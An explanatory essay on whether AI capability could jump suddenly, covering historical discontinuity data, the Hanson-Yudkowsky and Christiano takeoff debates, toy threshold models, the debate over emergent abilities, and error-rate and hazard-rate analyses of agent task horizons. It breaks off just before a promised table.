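# Threshold and criticality arguments for sudden jumps in AI capability

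## What a threshold argument claims

A threshold argument is a case for expecting AI capability to change abruptly once some quantity passes a critical level, even if computing power, data and research effort all grow smoothly. One proposed quantity is the error rate, which may have to fall below some level before a system can carry out long jobs. Others are the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of goals, the generality of its intelligence, and the strength of the feedback when AI systems help to build better AI systems. The arguments bear on how much warning people would get before AI became far more powerful.

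In an invented example, a software agent (an AI system that works through a job step by step on its own) attempts a hundred tasks that would each take a skilled person eight hours, and it finishes six. Sixteen months later, its successor finishes 84. Someone who tried only those two systems might well conclude that a new ability had suddenly appeared in between. But a researcher who tracked the agent's time horizon would have seen only steady growth, starting at two hours and doubling every four months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The figures here assume that the agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work.

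| Months elapsed | Time horizon | One-hour tasks completed | Day-long tasks completed | Month-long tasks (160 hours) completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 71% | 6% | about 0% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 84% | 25% | about 0% |
| 8 | 8 hours | 92% | 50% | about 0% |
| 12 | 16 hours | 96% | 71% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 32 hours | 98% | 84% | 3% |

The case has the three parts of every threshold argument: an input that rises smoothly (the time horizon), a critical level (a day's work) and an output that is supposed to change abruptly at that level (the share of day-long tasks completed). *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It written to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes a "threshold effect" with the same structure, in which a little more of the same underlying stuff causes a large change.

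Transatlantic travel is a historical example. Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but this progress didn't affect the record for the crossing until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the record-holding liner. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes the jump to a threshold in range, which meant that years of gradual improvement in speed showed up in the record all at once.

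### Four claims that people run together

"Sudden progress" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

A quantity's level may jump far above its trend and then rise no further for a long time. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and according to Grace, apparently no one built a larger one for some forty years.

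The growth rate may instead change and stay changed. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, according to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a collection of historical cases by the research group AI Impacts. The number of books did not jump much more at that moment than it had in nearby centuries, but the faster growth lasted.

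A rise can also be very fast and still continuous, with each step following from the last along one curve. Whether it counts as a jump depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when extrapolated in the usual way, along a straight line or an exponential, but none when fitted with a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a finite date. Fitting a hyperbola also shrinks the jump made by the steamship *Great Eastern* from about 400 years' progress to 11 or 13.

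Finally, the jump may appear in only one measure. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per unit weight of explosive by the equivalent of about seven thousand years of earlier progress. AI Impacts found no clear gain in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, but its evidence for this was weak.

The four are logically separate but often occur together. Grace found a sharp change in growth rate in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She offers this as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a jump in some measure of AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

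### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress on some measure well above what past progress would lead one to expect, and expresses its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those above 100 years as large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

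Researchers examined 38 trends and found that 20 contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and that ten events produced large, robust discontinuities. These rates are roughly an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump. The two AI trends, chess program ratings and image recognition error rates, contained no jumps of ten years or more.

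That last result is weaker evidence of smoothness than it sounds, because ten years of past progress is an enormous amount in a fast-moving field. For the agent in the table, it would be thirty doublings, which would multiply its time horizon by about a billion. If a laboratory released a system that quadrupled the horizon overnight, customers would surely notice, but the discontinuity would equal only eight months of past progress.

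AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, as a special case. None convinced the group that a large discontinuity was more likely for AGI than the "extremely low" base rate for all technologies would suggest, although they left the question open. Grace (2018) announced the collection in *Will AI see sudden progress?* and added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the matter disagreed.

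They respond to the idea that AI will speed up its own development by arguing that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate anything. They say they would take the idea seriously if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth.

Their other reply concerns cases where the payoff jumps at a threshold. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because buyers would pay for the improvement. By this reasoning, the measures people care about most directly should change most smoothly.

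But manufacturers can only spend towards a threshold if they know where it is. Yudkowsky and Soares stress on their companion page that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie or how close current systems are to them. Nuclear weapons illustrate the problem. Grace notes that physicists seem to have understood that such weapons were possible only after developing them at huge scale was already well worthwhile. AI Impacts itself describes the payoff argument as theoretical and does not know how well history supports it.

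Estimates of the base rate have also risen since they wrote. After the fuller count of 2020, Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* sampled fifty technologies and estimated a rate of big discontinuities well above the 5% discussed there. These higher estimates don't make any particular argument about AI sound, but they do reduce the evidence such an argument needs.

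### Jumps to general AI and jumps after it

People who predict a "hard takeoff" may mean either of two events, which Ben Garfinkel (2020) named in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. Sudden emergence is a jump to AGI, in which a long run of systems of little consequence is followed by one that transforms a great deal. Explosive aftermath is a sudden transformation of capability once AGI exists. *Sudden emergence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, describes the first as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI".

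General AI could arrive suddenly without then improving itself rapidly, and the reverse is also possible. It might arrive by small steps and then improve itself very quickly, in which case people would at least have had years of experience with weaker systems. It might also arrive abruptly and then stall on research problems that take a long time to solve at any level of intelligence.

Most of the proposed mechanisms concern the emergence of AGI. Any sudden jump caused by falling error rates, the onset of goal-directed agency or some last ingredient of generality would come on the way to AGI. The research loop would operate mainly afterward, but AI Impacts points out that it could begin once AI reaches human level at AI development alone, perhaps well before it is human-level in general. The loop might then carry AI the rest of the way to generality. Error rates also matter to the loop, since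 research consists largely of long tasks.

### From Good's explosion to the takeoff debates

The research loop is also the mechanism with the longest history. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a paper that defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with that concept, although Alan Turing had compared a mind to an atomic pile fifteen years earlier. A machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity can certainly do AI research, but a lesser machine might manage it too, so Good's argument gives a sufficient critical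 level without showing where the loop starts. It also doesn't establish how long each round of improvement takes.

Those gaps became the subject of a long dispute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued over whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Robin Hanson, an economist, began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which plans to take over the world economy by improving a set of tools that improve one another. He observed that tools often aid each other in cycles, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

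The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he set out to exploit this. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the reason was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community.

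Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's failure and the success of human brains to how early advantages accumulate and how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* treats such cycles as a source of discontinuity and uses the first nuclear reactor as an example.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later argued the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He claimed that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that this version will already transform the world. From this he predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse version often does come first, but in a sense that does not help the argument.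 For example, an almost critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier." He expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI abruptly ended the world.

His wider objection was that smooth progress in technology need not produce smooth progress in cognition, and smooth progress in cognition need not produce a smooth increase in impact. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained only a small amount of new technique, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was still overestimating the size of that jump.

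### How wide the transition is, and what it reaches

Much of the 2021 disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about how quickly AI would improve. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean five days, while Christiano's readers would assume five years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute, the difference matters because a gradual takeoff would allow time to test AI systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board, while a fast one would come with little warning.

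So the useful quantity is the transition width, meaning how much the input must change for the output to go from 10% to 90% of its full change, or how long that takes at the current pace. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar way to measure takeoff, by estimating the time between AI that can automate 20% of jobs and AI that can automate all of them. For the agent in the table, the share of day-long tasks completed goes from 10% to 90% while the time horizon grows about 22-fold. At one doubling every four months, that takes almost eighteen months. People would have time to respond, though perhaps not much time for legislatures to act.

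Testing a proposed threshold means asking how long the change takes and whether it reaches overall capability or stays within one task or measure. In the table, only the column for day-long tasks appears to flip from failure to success. The agent could already do most one-hour tasks at the start, and it still fails 97% of the month-long ones at the end. A threshold that transformed overall capability would have to shift many such columns within the same short period.

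## How gradual change can produce a sharp effect

A smooth input can have an abrupt effect because the parts of a system join up, because the system has two stable states, or because the effect is measured with a cut-off. Simple mathematical models of these cases predict very different transition widths, and only some of the effects remain under a different measure.

### When parts join up

Suppose a country has a million towns and no roads, and a builder adds roads one at a time between random pairs of towns. At first the roads form only small clusters, such as a pair of towns or a chain of five. But once the average town has more than one road, a single cluster begins to include a substantial share of all the towns.

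Let c be the average number of roads per town and S the share of towns in the largest cluster. A town is outside that cluster only if none of its roads leads into it. The average town has cS roads into the cluster, and in a very large random network the chance of having none is e^(−cS). That chance equals the share of towns outside the cluster, 1 − S, so S = 1 − e^(−cS).

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. If c is greater than 1, a positive solution also appears, which gives the size of the largest cluster.

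| Average roads per town (c) | Share of towns in the largest cluster (S) | Chance that two random towns are both in it (S²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 63% |
| 3.0 | 94% | 88% |

The share grows continuously from zero as c passes 1, but its slope changes abruptly there. Just above that point, the share is roughly 2(c − 1), so going 1% past the threshold brings only about 2% of towns into the cluster. The share goes from 10% to 90% as c rises from 1.05 to 2.56, which takes about 2.4 times as many roads. If the number of roads doubled every four months, this transition would take about five months.

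Someone who counted the roads at a single town would notice nothing special at c = 1. The change shows only in a measure of the whole network, and the location of the threshold depends on the measure. With a million towns, the large cluster starts to form at about 500,000 roads, but it takes about 6.9 million before every town is likely to be connected. Anyone who argues that capability arrives "once the pieces connect" should therefore say whether connecting most of the pieces would be enough.

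The kink is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network. In a finite network, the largest cluster always has a share above zero, and when particular clusters merge depends on chance. At c = 1, the largest cluster contains on the order of n^(2/3) of the n towns, which is around 10% of a network of 1,000 towns and around 1% of a network of a million. The range of c over which the kink looks rounded shrinks at a similar rate.

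### Systems with two stable states

A light switch barely moves under gentle pressure, then snaps over when pushed harder. It stays there when the pressure is released, until someone pushes it the other way.

A simple equation with this behaviour is dx/dt = u + x − x³. Here x is the state of the system, u is the push from outside, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The x term amplifies any movement away from zero, while the −x³ term keeps x from growing without limit. With no push, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = +1. It could also balance at 0, but the slightest disturbance would send it toward −1 or +1.

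The table shows where x settles if someone starts at the lower state, raises u very slowly, and then lowers it again.

| Push (u) | x while u is rising | x while u is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.30 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

As u rises, the lower resting point and the balancing point move towards each other until they meet and vanish at u = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. x can then settle only on the upper branch. It stays there even if u returns to 0.38, and drops again only when u falls below −0.385. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

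This transition has no width in u, since an arbitrarily small extra push is enough to trigger it, but it can still be slow. The system takes roughly 20 units of time to cross with u held at 0.4, and roughly 70 at 0.386, because it moves slowly near where the old resting point used to be.

The jump also requires the self-reinforcement to be strong enough. If the x term becomes bx, the critical push is 2(b/3)^1.5, which falls from 0.385 at b = 1 to 0.048 at b = 0.25. Once friction cancels the reinforcement and b reaches zero, there is no jump, and x follows u along a single curve. An argument for a sudden jump in AI capability must therefore show that a self-reinforcing process is strong enough, not just that one exists.

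The equation also leaves out random disturbances, which could push a real system into the other state early. A hundred identical systems might therefore switch at slightly different values of u, and their average would rise smoothly even though each system jumped.

### What physicists mean by a phase transition

In physics, a control variable is a quantity that someone changes, such as temperature, and an order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes one state from another. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, divides phase transitions into two kinds. In a first-order transition, a basic quantity such as density jumps, while in a continuous transition the change is gentler, though some aspect of it is still sudden. The network of towns has a continuous transition, and the size of the largest cluster is one of the order parameters Kadanoff lists.

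A magnet can show both kinds of behaviour. Slowly reversing the magnetic field around a cold magnet makes its magnetisation jump from one direction to the other, much as x jumps in the two-state equation. The jump shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at a critical temperature, as it does in the equation when b falls to zero.

Physicists say that an exactly sharp transition requires an infinite system because they calculate a magnet's properties from a sum of smooth exponential terms, one for each possible arrangement of its atoms. A finite magnet has a finite number of terms, and a finite sum of smooth terms is always smooth, whereas an infinite sum can have a break. Kadanoff recounts that physicists at a 1937 meeting could not agree on whether this kind of calculation could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

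A simplified model of a magnet shows how a transition can narrow as the system grows. Suppose each atom can point up or down, and let h be the strength of the magnetic field relative to thermal energy. One atom's average alignment is tanh(h), which rises gradually from −1 to +1 as h increases. If N atoms always point the same way, their average alignment is tanh(Nh), and the transition is N times narrower. Moving the average from −0.8 to +0.8 takes a change in h of about 2.2 for one atom, 0.022 for a hundred, and 2 × 10⁻²³ for the 10²³ atoms in roughly ten grams of iron. If the atoms don't influence one another, the average is still tanh(h) however many there are, so large numbers make a transition sharp only when the parts interact.

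The two-state equation seems to break the rule that a perfectly sharp jump requires an infinity, since it produces such a jump and nothing in it is infinite. It resembles a mean field theory, which replaces the individual influences on each part with their average. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, notes that mean field theory does not respect the requirement for an infinity. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) says the argument for this requirement falls short of a rigorous theorem, and mentions efforts to build a theory of transitions in finite systems.

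None of this counts much against a phase transition in AI, because a glass of water is also finite and still freezes sharply enough for any practical purpose.

### Borrowing the term for AI

Someone who predicts a phase transition in AI should be able to name a control variable, an order parameter, and a reason why the parts would change together. Yudkowsky and Soares have all three for nuclear fission on their companion page at If Anyone Builds It, where they use the example of neutrons from one split atom splitting others. For AI, they mention several things that might push a system over a threshold, including a model three or four times larger or a fix for poor long-term memory. They don't choose between these or identify a measurable quantity that would jump. They therefore argue that thresholds are plausible, but don't estimate how wide one would be.

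In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in language models, which are absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. Scores typically stay at the level of random guessing up to some model size and then climb well above it. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to computer science, calls the comparison with a phase transition "more than just a physics metaphor" and credits Wei's paper with making the comparison rigorous.

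Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, dispute the comparison with phase transitions. They point out that temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model covers a huge body of text, a huge set of interdependent parameters, or both. It is also unclear whether the models have distinct phases. A test score describes only outward behaviour, so it can't show that the network has reorganised internally. They find a study more persuasive when it links a drop in error to the appearance of a new internal structure for handling syntax.

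They would also not use the word "emergent" for a program that suddenly starts working when someone adds its last component. That may be good terminology, but the program would still have a threshold, and its owner would see an abrupt change. An argument for sudden AI progress doesn't need the physics if there is some other reason to expect a narrow transition.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A badly chosen test is a less plausible explanation for these jumps than for a jump in one score. However, the models were small, and a sudden change in how a small model uses words could have little to do with a jump in general ability.

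### Cut-offs in the measure

Suppose the marks in a large class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, and the pass mark is 50. As teaching improves and the average rises from 43.6 to 56.4, the share of students who pass goes from 10% to 90%. That change always takes a rise of 2.56 standard deviations, so if the standard deviation were one point, the average would need to rise by only 2.6 points. The pass rate would rise sharply even though every student was improving gradually.

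Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many emergent abilities appear because a scoring rule turns gradual improvement into a sharp jump. One common rule, exact match, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each of L tokens (the small chunks of text it produces) right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. Another rule, for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise.

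Three-digit addition is a well-known case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer had three equally difficult digits, the chance of getting a single digit right would have been about 22%, 43% and 93%. The improvement is still large, but the smallest model no longer looks unable to add.

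Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of model size, which also implies a width for the transition. If the loss is inversely proportional to size, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the model grows 22-fold. Longer answers shift the transition towards larger models but don't change this ratio. If the loss falls only with the square root of size, the model must grow almost 480-fold. The GPT-3 models they tested had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a 22-fold transition could fit inside the 26-fold gap between the last two, and a graph of the four models might then show an ability appearing suddenly.

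"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring method can make gradual improvement look sudden. When GPT-3's arithmetic was rescored by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp rises gave way to what the paper judged to be smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice rule. The paper also created an "emergent" ability in networks that compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a well-chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

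Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models appeared to be products of the analysis, but they allowed that others might be genuine.

### Later evidence on emergent abilities

Berti and colleagues still think the paper overreached. They note that one of its graphs uses a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They also doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic skill, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Wei's team had also already found a few tasks where scores jumped even with partial credit, including modified arithmetic (ordinary sums with a changed rule) and translation from French to English.

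Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed a formula to detect sharp rises in BIG-Bench scores. It divides the total range of the scores by the typical step between neighbouring models, and Berti and colleagues report that a case counted as emergent only if the result exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. The finding that few measures show emergence therefore depends partly on a strict cut-off.

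Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than thirty models and tested them on twelve sets of questions. Performance on eight sets improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved gradually. For the exam questions, the pattern remained when they used a continuous measure, the probability a model gave to the right answer. This is a kink like the one in the network of towns, with no sign of a jump.

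Du and colleagues also found that models of different sizes performed alike if they had the same training loss. That would make loss the kind of simple, one-number control variable that Krakauer and colleagues found missing. But loss isn't always reliable. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models matched on this kind of measure but had very different abilities after the type of data changed.

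Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck plays a large part in whether a model gains a capability. They trained hundreds of small models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that generalised well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful models rose more smoothly. The two groups also appeared when error was measured on a continuous scale.

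These experiments support both sides of the argument, because a single model either learns the method or doesn't, yet the probability of learning it changes gradually with size. There was also a real threshold at three layers, below which no model succeeded, but most models succeeded only at a size well above it. The pattern resembles the two-state system with random disturbances. These networks were very small, but Zhao and colleagues saw similar groups when they partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that included exam questions.

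Averages over many different models look smoother. A survey by Berti and colleagues reports that Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models. This is fairly good evidence against a size at which models in general suddenly improve. It is weaker evidence about individual models, because jumps at different sizes would blur together in the average. The survey also reports that Gu and colleagues did find sharp transitions in a continuous measure when they varied a model's size and the proportion of factual biographies in its training data.

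Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a cut-off can produce the pattern in the early graphs. It probably explains many of them, but the later experiments make it hard to believe it explains them all. Textbooks such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describe the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### What survives a change of scale

Even without a cut-off, the choice of axis can change where a jump appears, or whether one appears at all. In the addition example, accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by about 19 points per doubling between the last two, so the curve is steepest at the end on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, which shows ratios, it is steepest at the beginning, because accuracy multiplies by about 6.5 per doubling at first and by less than 2 afterwards. Both graphs are correct,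 so a claim that the ability "took off" at a particular size depends on the axis used.

Some features don't depend on this choice. Continuously stretching or squeezing the axis can change the size of a true jump but cannot remove it. Hysteresis also survives, because the system still has two different states at the same input. Rescaling can smooth out a kink, though. In the table for the towns, S leaves zero at a sharp angle, while S² starts flat and curves upward. Both are zero below c = 1 and positive above it, so the threshold stays in the same place.

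Gradual change can produce a steep curve, and a cut-off can create a gap where none existed. The most convincing evidence of a jump would therefore come from a continuous measure, applied to individual systems at closely spaced levels of the input. Even then, researchers could show only that the transition is narrower than the spacing between neighbouring systems.

AI Impacts excludes jumps from zero when it counts discontinuities, because every measure that starts at zero makes one such jump, which amounts to infinitely many years of past progress. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production.

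A cut-off may still matter a great deal if it reflects a real constraint. Early aeroplanes needed enough range to cross the whole Atlantic, and a customer may have no use for a program that almost runs. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgements have thresholds. For these cases, AI Impacts suggests looking at broader measures that existed beforehand. It argues that if AI suddenly gained a trait that could revolutionise the economy, an older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should also jump.

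## Small error rates and long tasks

One uncorrected mistake can spoil the result of a long job. If an agent moves a company's records to a new database in 1,000 steps and gets 999 of them right, the database may still not work. According to the error-rate argument, jobs like this fail almost every time until mistakes become rare enough, and then they begin to succeed.

As with exact-match scoring, an agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p completes the task with probability p^n, if the steps are independent and any error fails the task. Setting p^n = 1/2 gives n = ln 2 / (−ln p), the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time.

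| Accuracy per step | 50% length | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 90% |

These three agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first is useless for the 1,000-step job and the third is fairly dependable.

To find the transition width, let e be the error rate per step. When e is small, p^n is very close to exp(−en). Success rises from 10% to 90% as en falls from 2.30 to 0.105, so the error rate must fall about 22-fold, or 4.5 halvings. The number of steps cancels out, so a million-step task goes through its transition later than a 1,000-step task but needs just as many halvings. If the error rate halves every four months, the transition takes about eighteen months, as for the agent in the opening table. If it halves every seven months, the transition takes about two and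 a half years.

The change looks much more abrupt when plotted against accuracy per step. Success on a ten-step task rises from 10% to 90% as accuracy per step rises from 79% to 99%. For a 1,000-step task, the same gain only requires accuracy to rise from 99.77% to 99.99%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula H = ln s / ln p, where p is a model's accuracy on each step and H is the length of task it completes with probability s. The paper describes sharp growth in this length once accuracy passes about 80%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps to the length completed with 50% probability, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 347. But the bend in the curve comes from the choice of axis. Each halving of a small error rate doubles the length, so there is no critical error rate unless the task length is fixed.

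Their main point, which doesn't depend on the bend, is that progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially. For the task length that a model completes half the time to keep doubling, its accuracy per step would need to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last.

### An experiment with running totals

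Sinha and colleagues also tested how well real models fit the formula. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolated how reliably a model carries out simple steps.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for about half of the runs to contain a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up and adding separately, the models were nearly perfect at both. Most of the errors came from having to keep track of the total at the same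 time.

The models also became less accurate as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so the length of the text was one cause. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the problem of length over 100 turns, but self-conditioning still reduced their accuracy.

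Thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, held steady in accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards success rather than likely text, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the record. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

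Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, which would imply about one error in 10,000 steps if errors were independent. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. Gaps this large show that a new training method can cut the error rate abruptly. When that happens, no threshold is needed to explain a sudden increase in the number of steps.

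Self-conditioning cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first mistake. It matters for tasks that tolerate some errors, where it makes recovery harder. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent tests that were more realistic, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and that success at keeping a running total doesn't guarantee success at real work.

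### Agents with a half-life

Real jobs rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead uses the hazard rate, the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next unit of a task. His data came from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software and research tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. Ord found that a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve.

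If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a 90% horizon of 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. Ord used METR's estimate at the time, that the horizon doubled every seven months, to calculate that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

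METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 59-minute tasks with 50% success and 15-minute tasks with 80% success. The constant-hazard model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which is close given the noise in the data. The model fitted people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

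*Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) adds, in its web version, that if the whole success curve stretches horizontally, the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, whatever the curve's shape. METR had found almost identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, so agents seemed to be improving in this way.

### Hazard rates that seem to fall

Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task. The chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/a)^κ), where a sets the scale and κ (kappa) sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises during the task if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. If κ is 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% each time the agent's progress through the task doubles.

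Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but κ was not clearly related to model size. He warned that the data were limited and that the Weibull curve fitted only about as well as METR's.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He put the typical κ for AI agents at about 0.6.

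A falling hazard widens the transition at both ends, so a weak agent sometimes completes tasks far longer than its 50% horizon, and a strong agent still fails some tasks far shorter than its own. For the Weibull curve, the 22-fold change becomes 22^(1/κ), which is about 31-fold for κ = 0.9 and 170-fold for κ = 0.6.

METR's own logistic curve provides a check. On this curve, the odds of failure rise by a constant factor each time task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6, which makes that factor about 1.8. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, which takes about 7.3 doublings of the horizon, or roughly 160-fold growth.

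The table applies the three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. The last two columns show how much the horizon must grow to raise the success rate on tasks of any given length from 10% to 90%, and how long that takes if the horizon doubles every four months.

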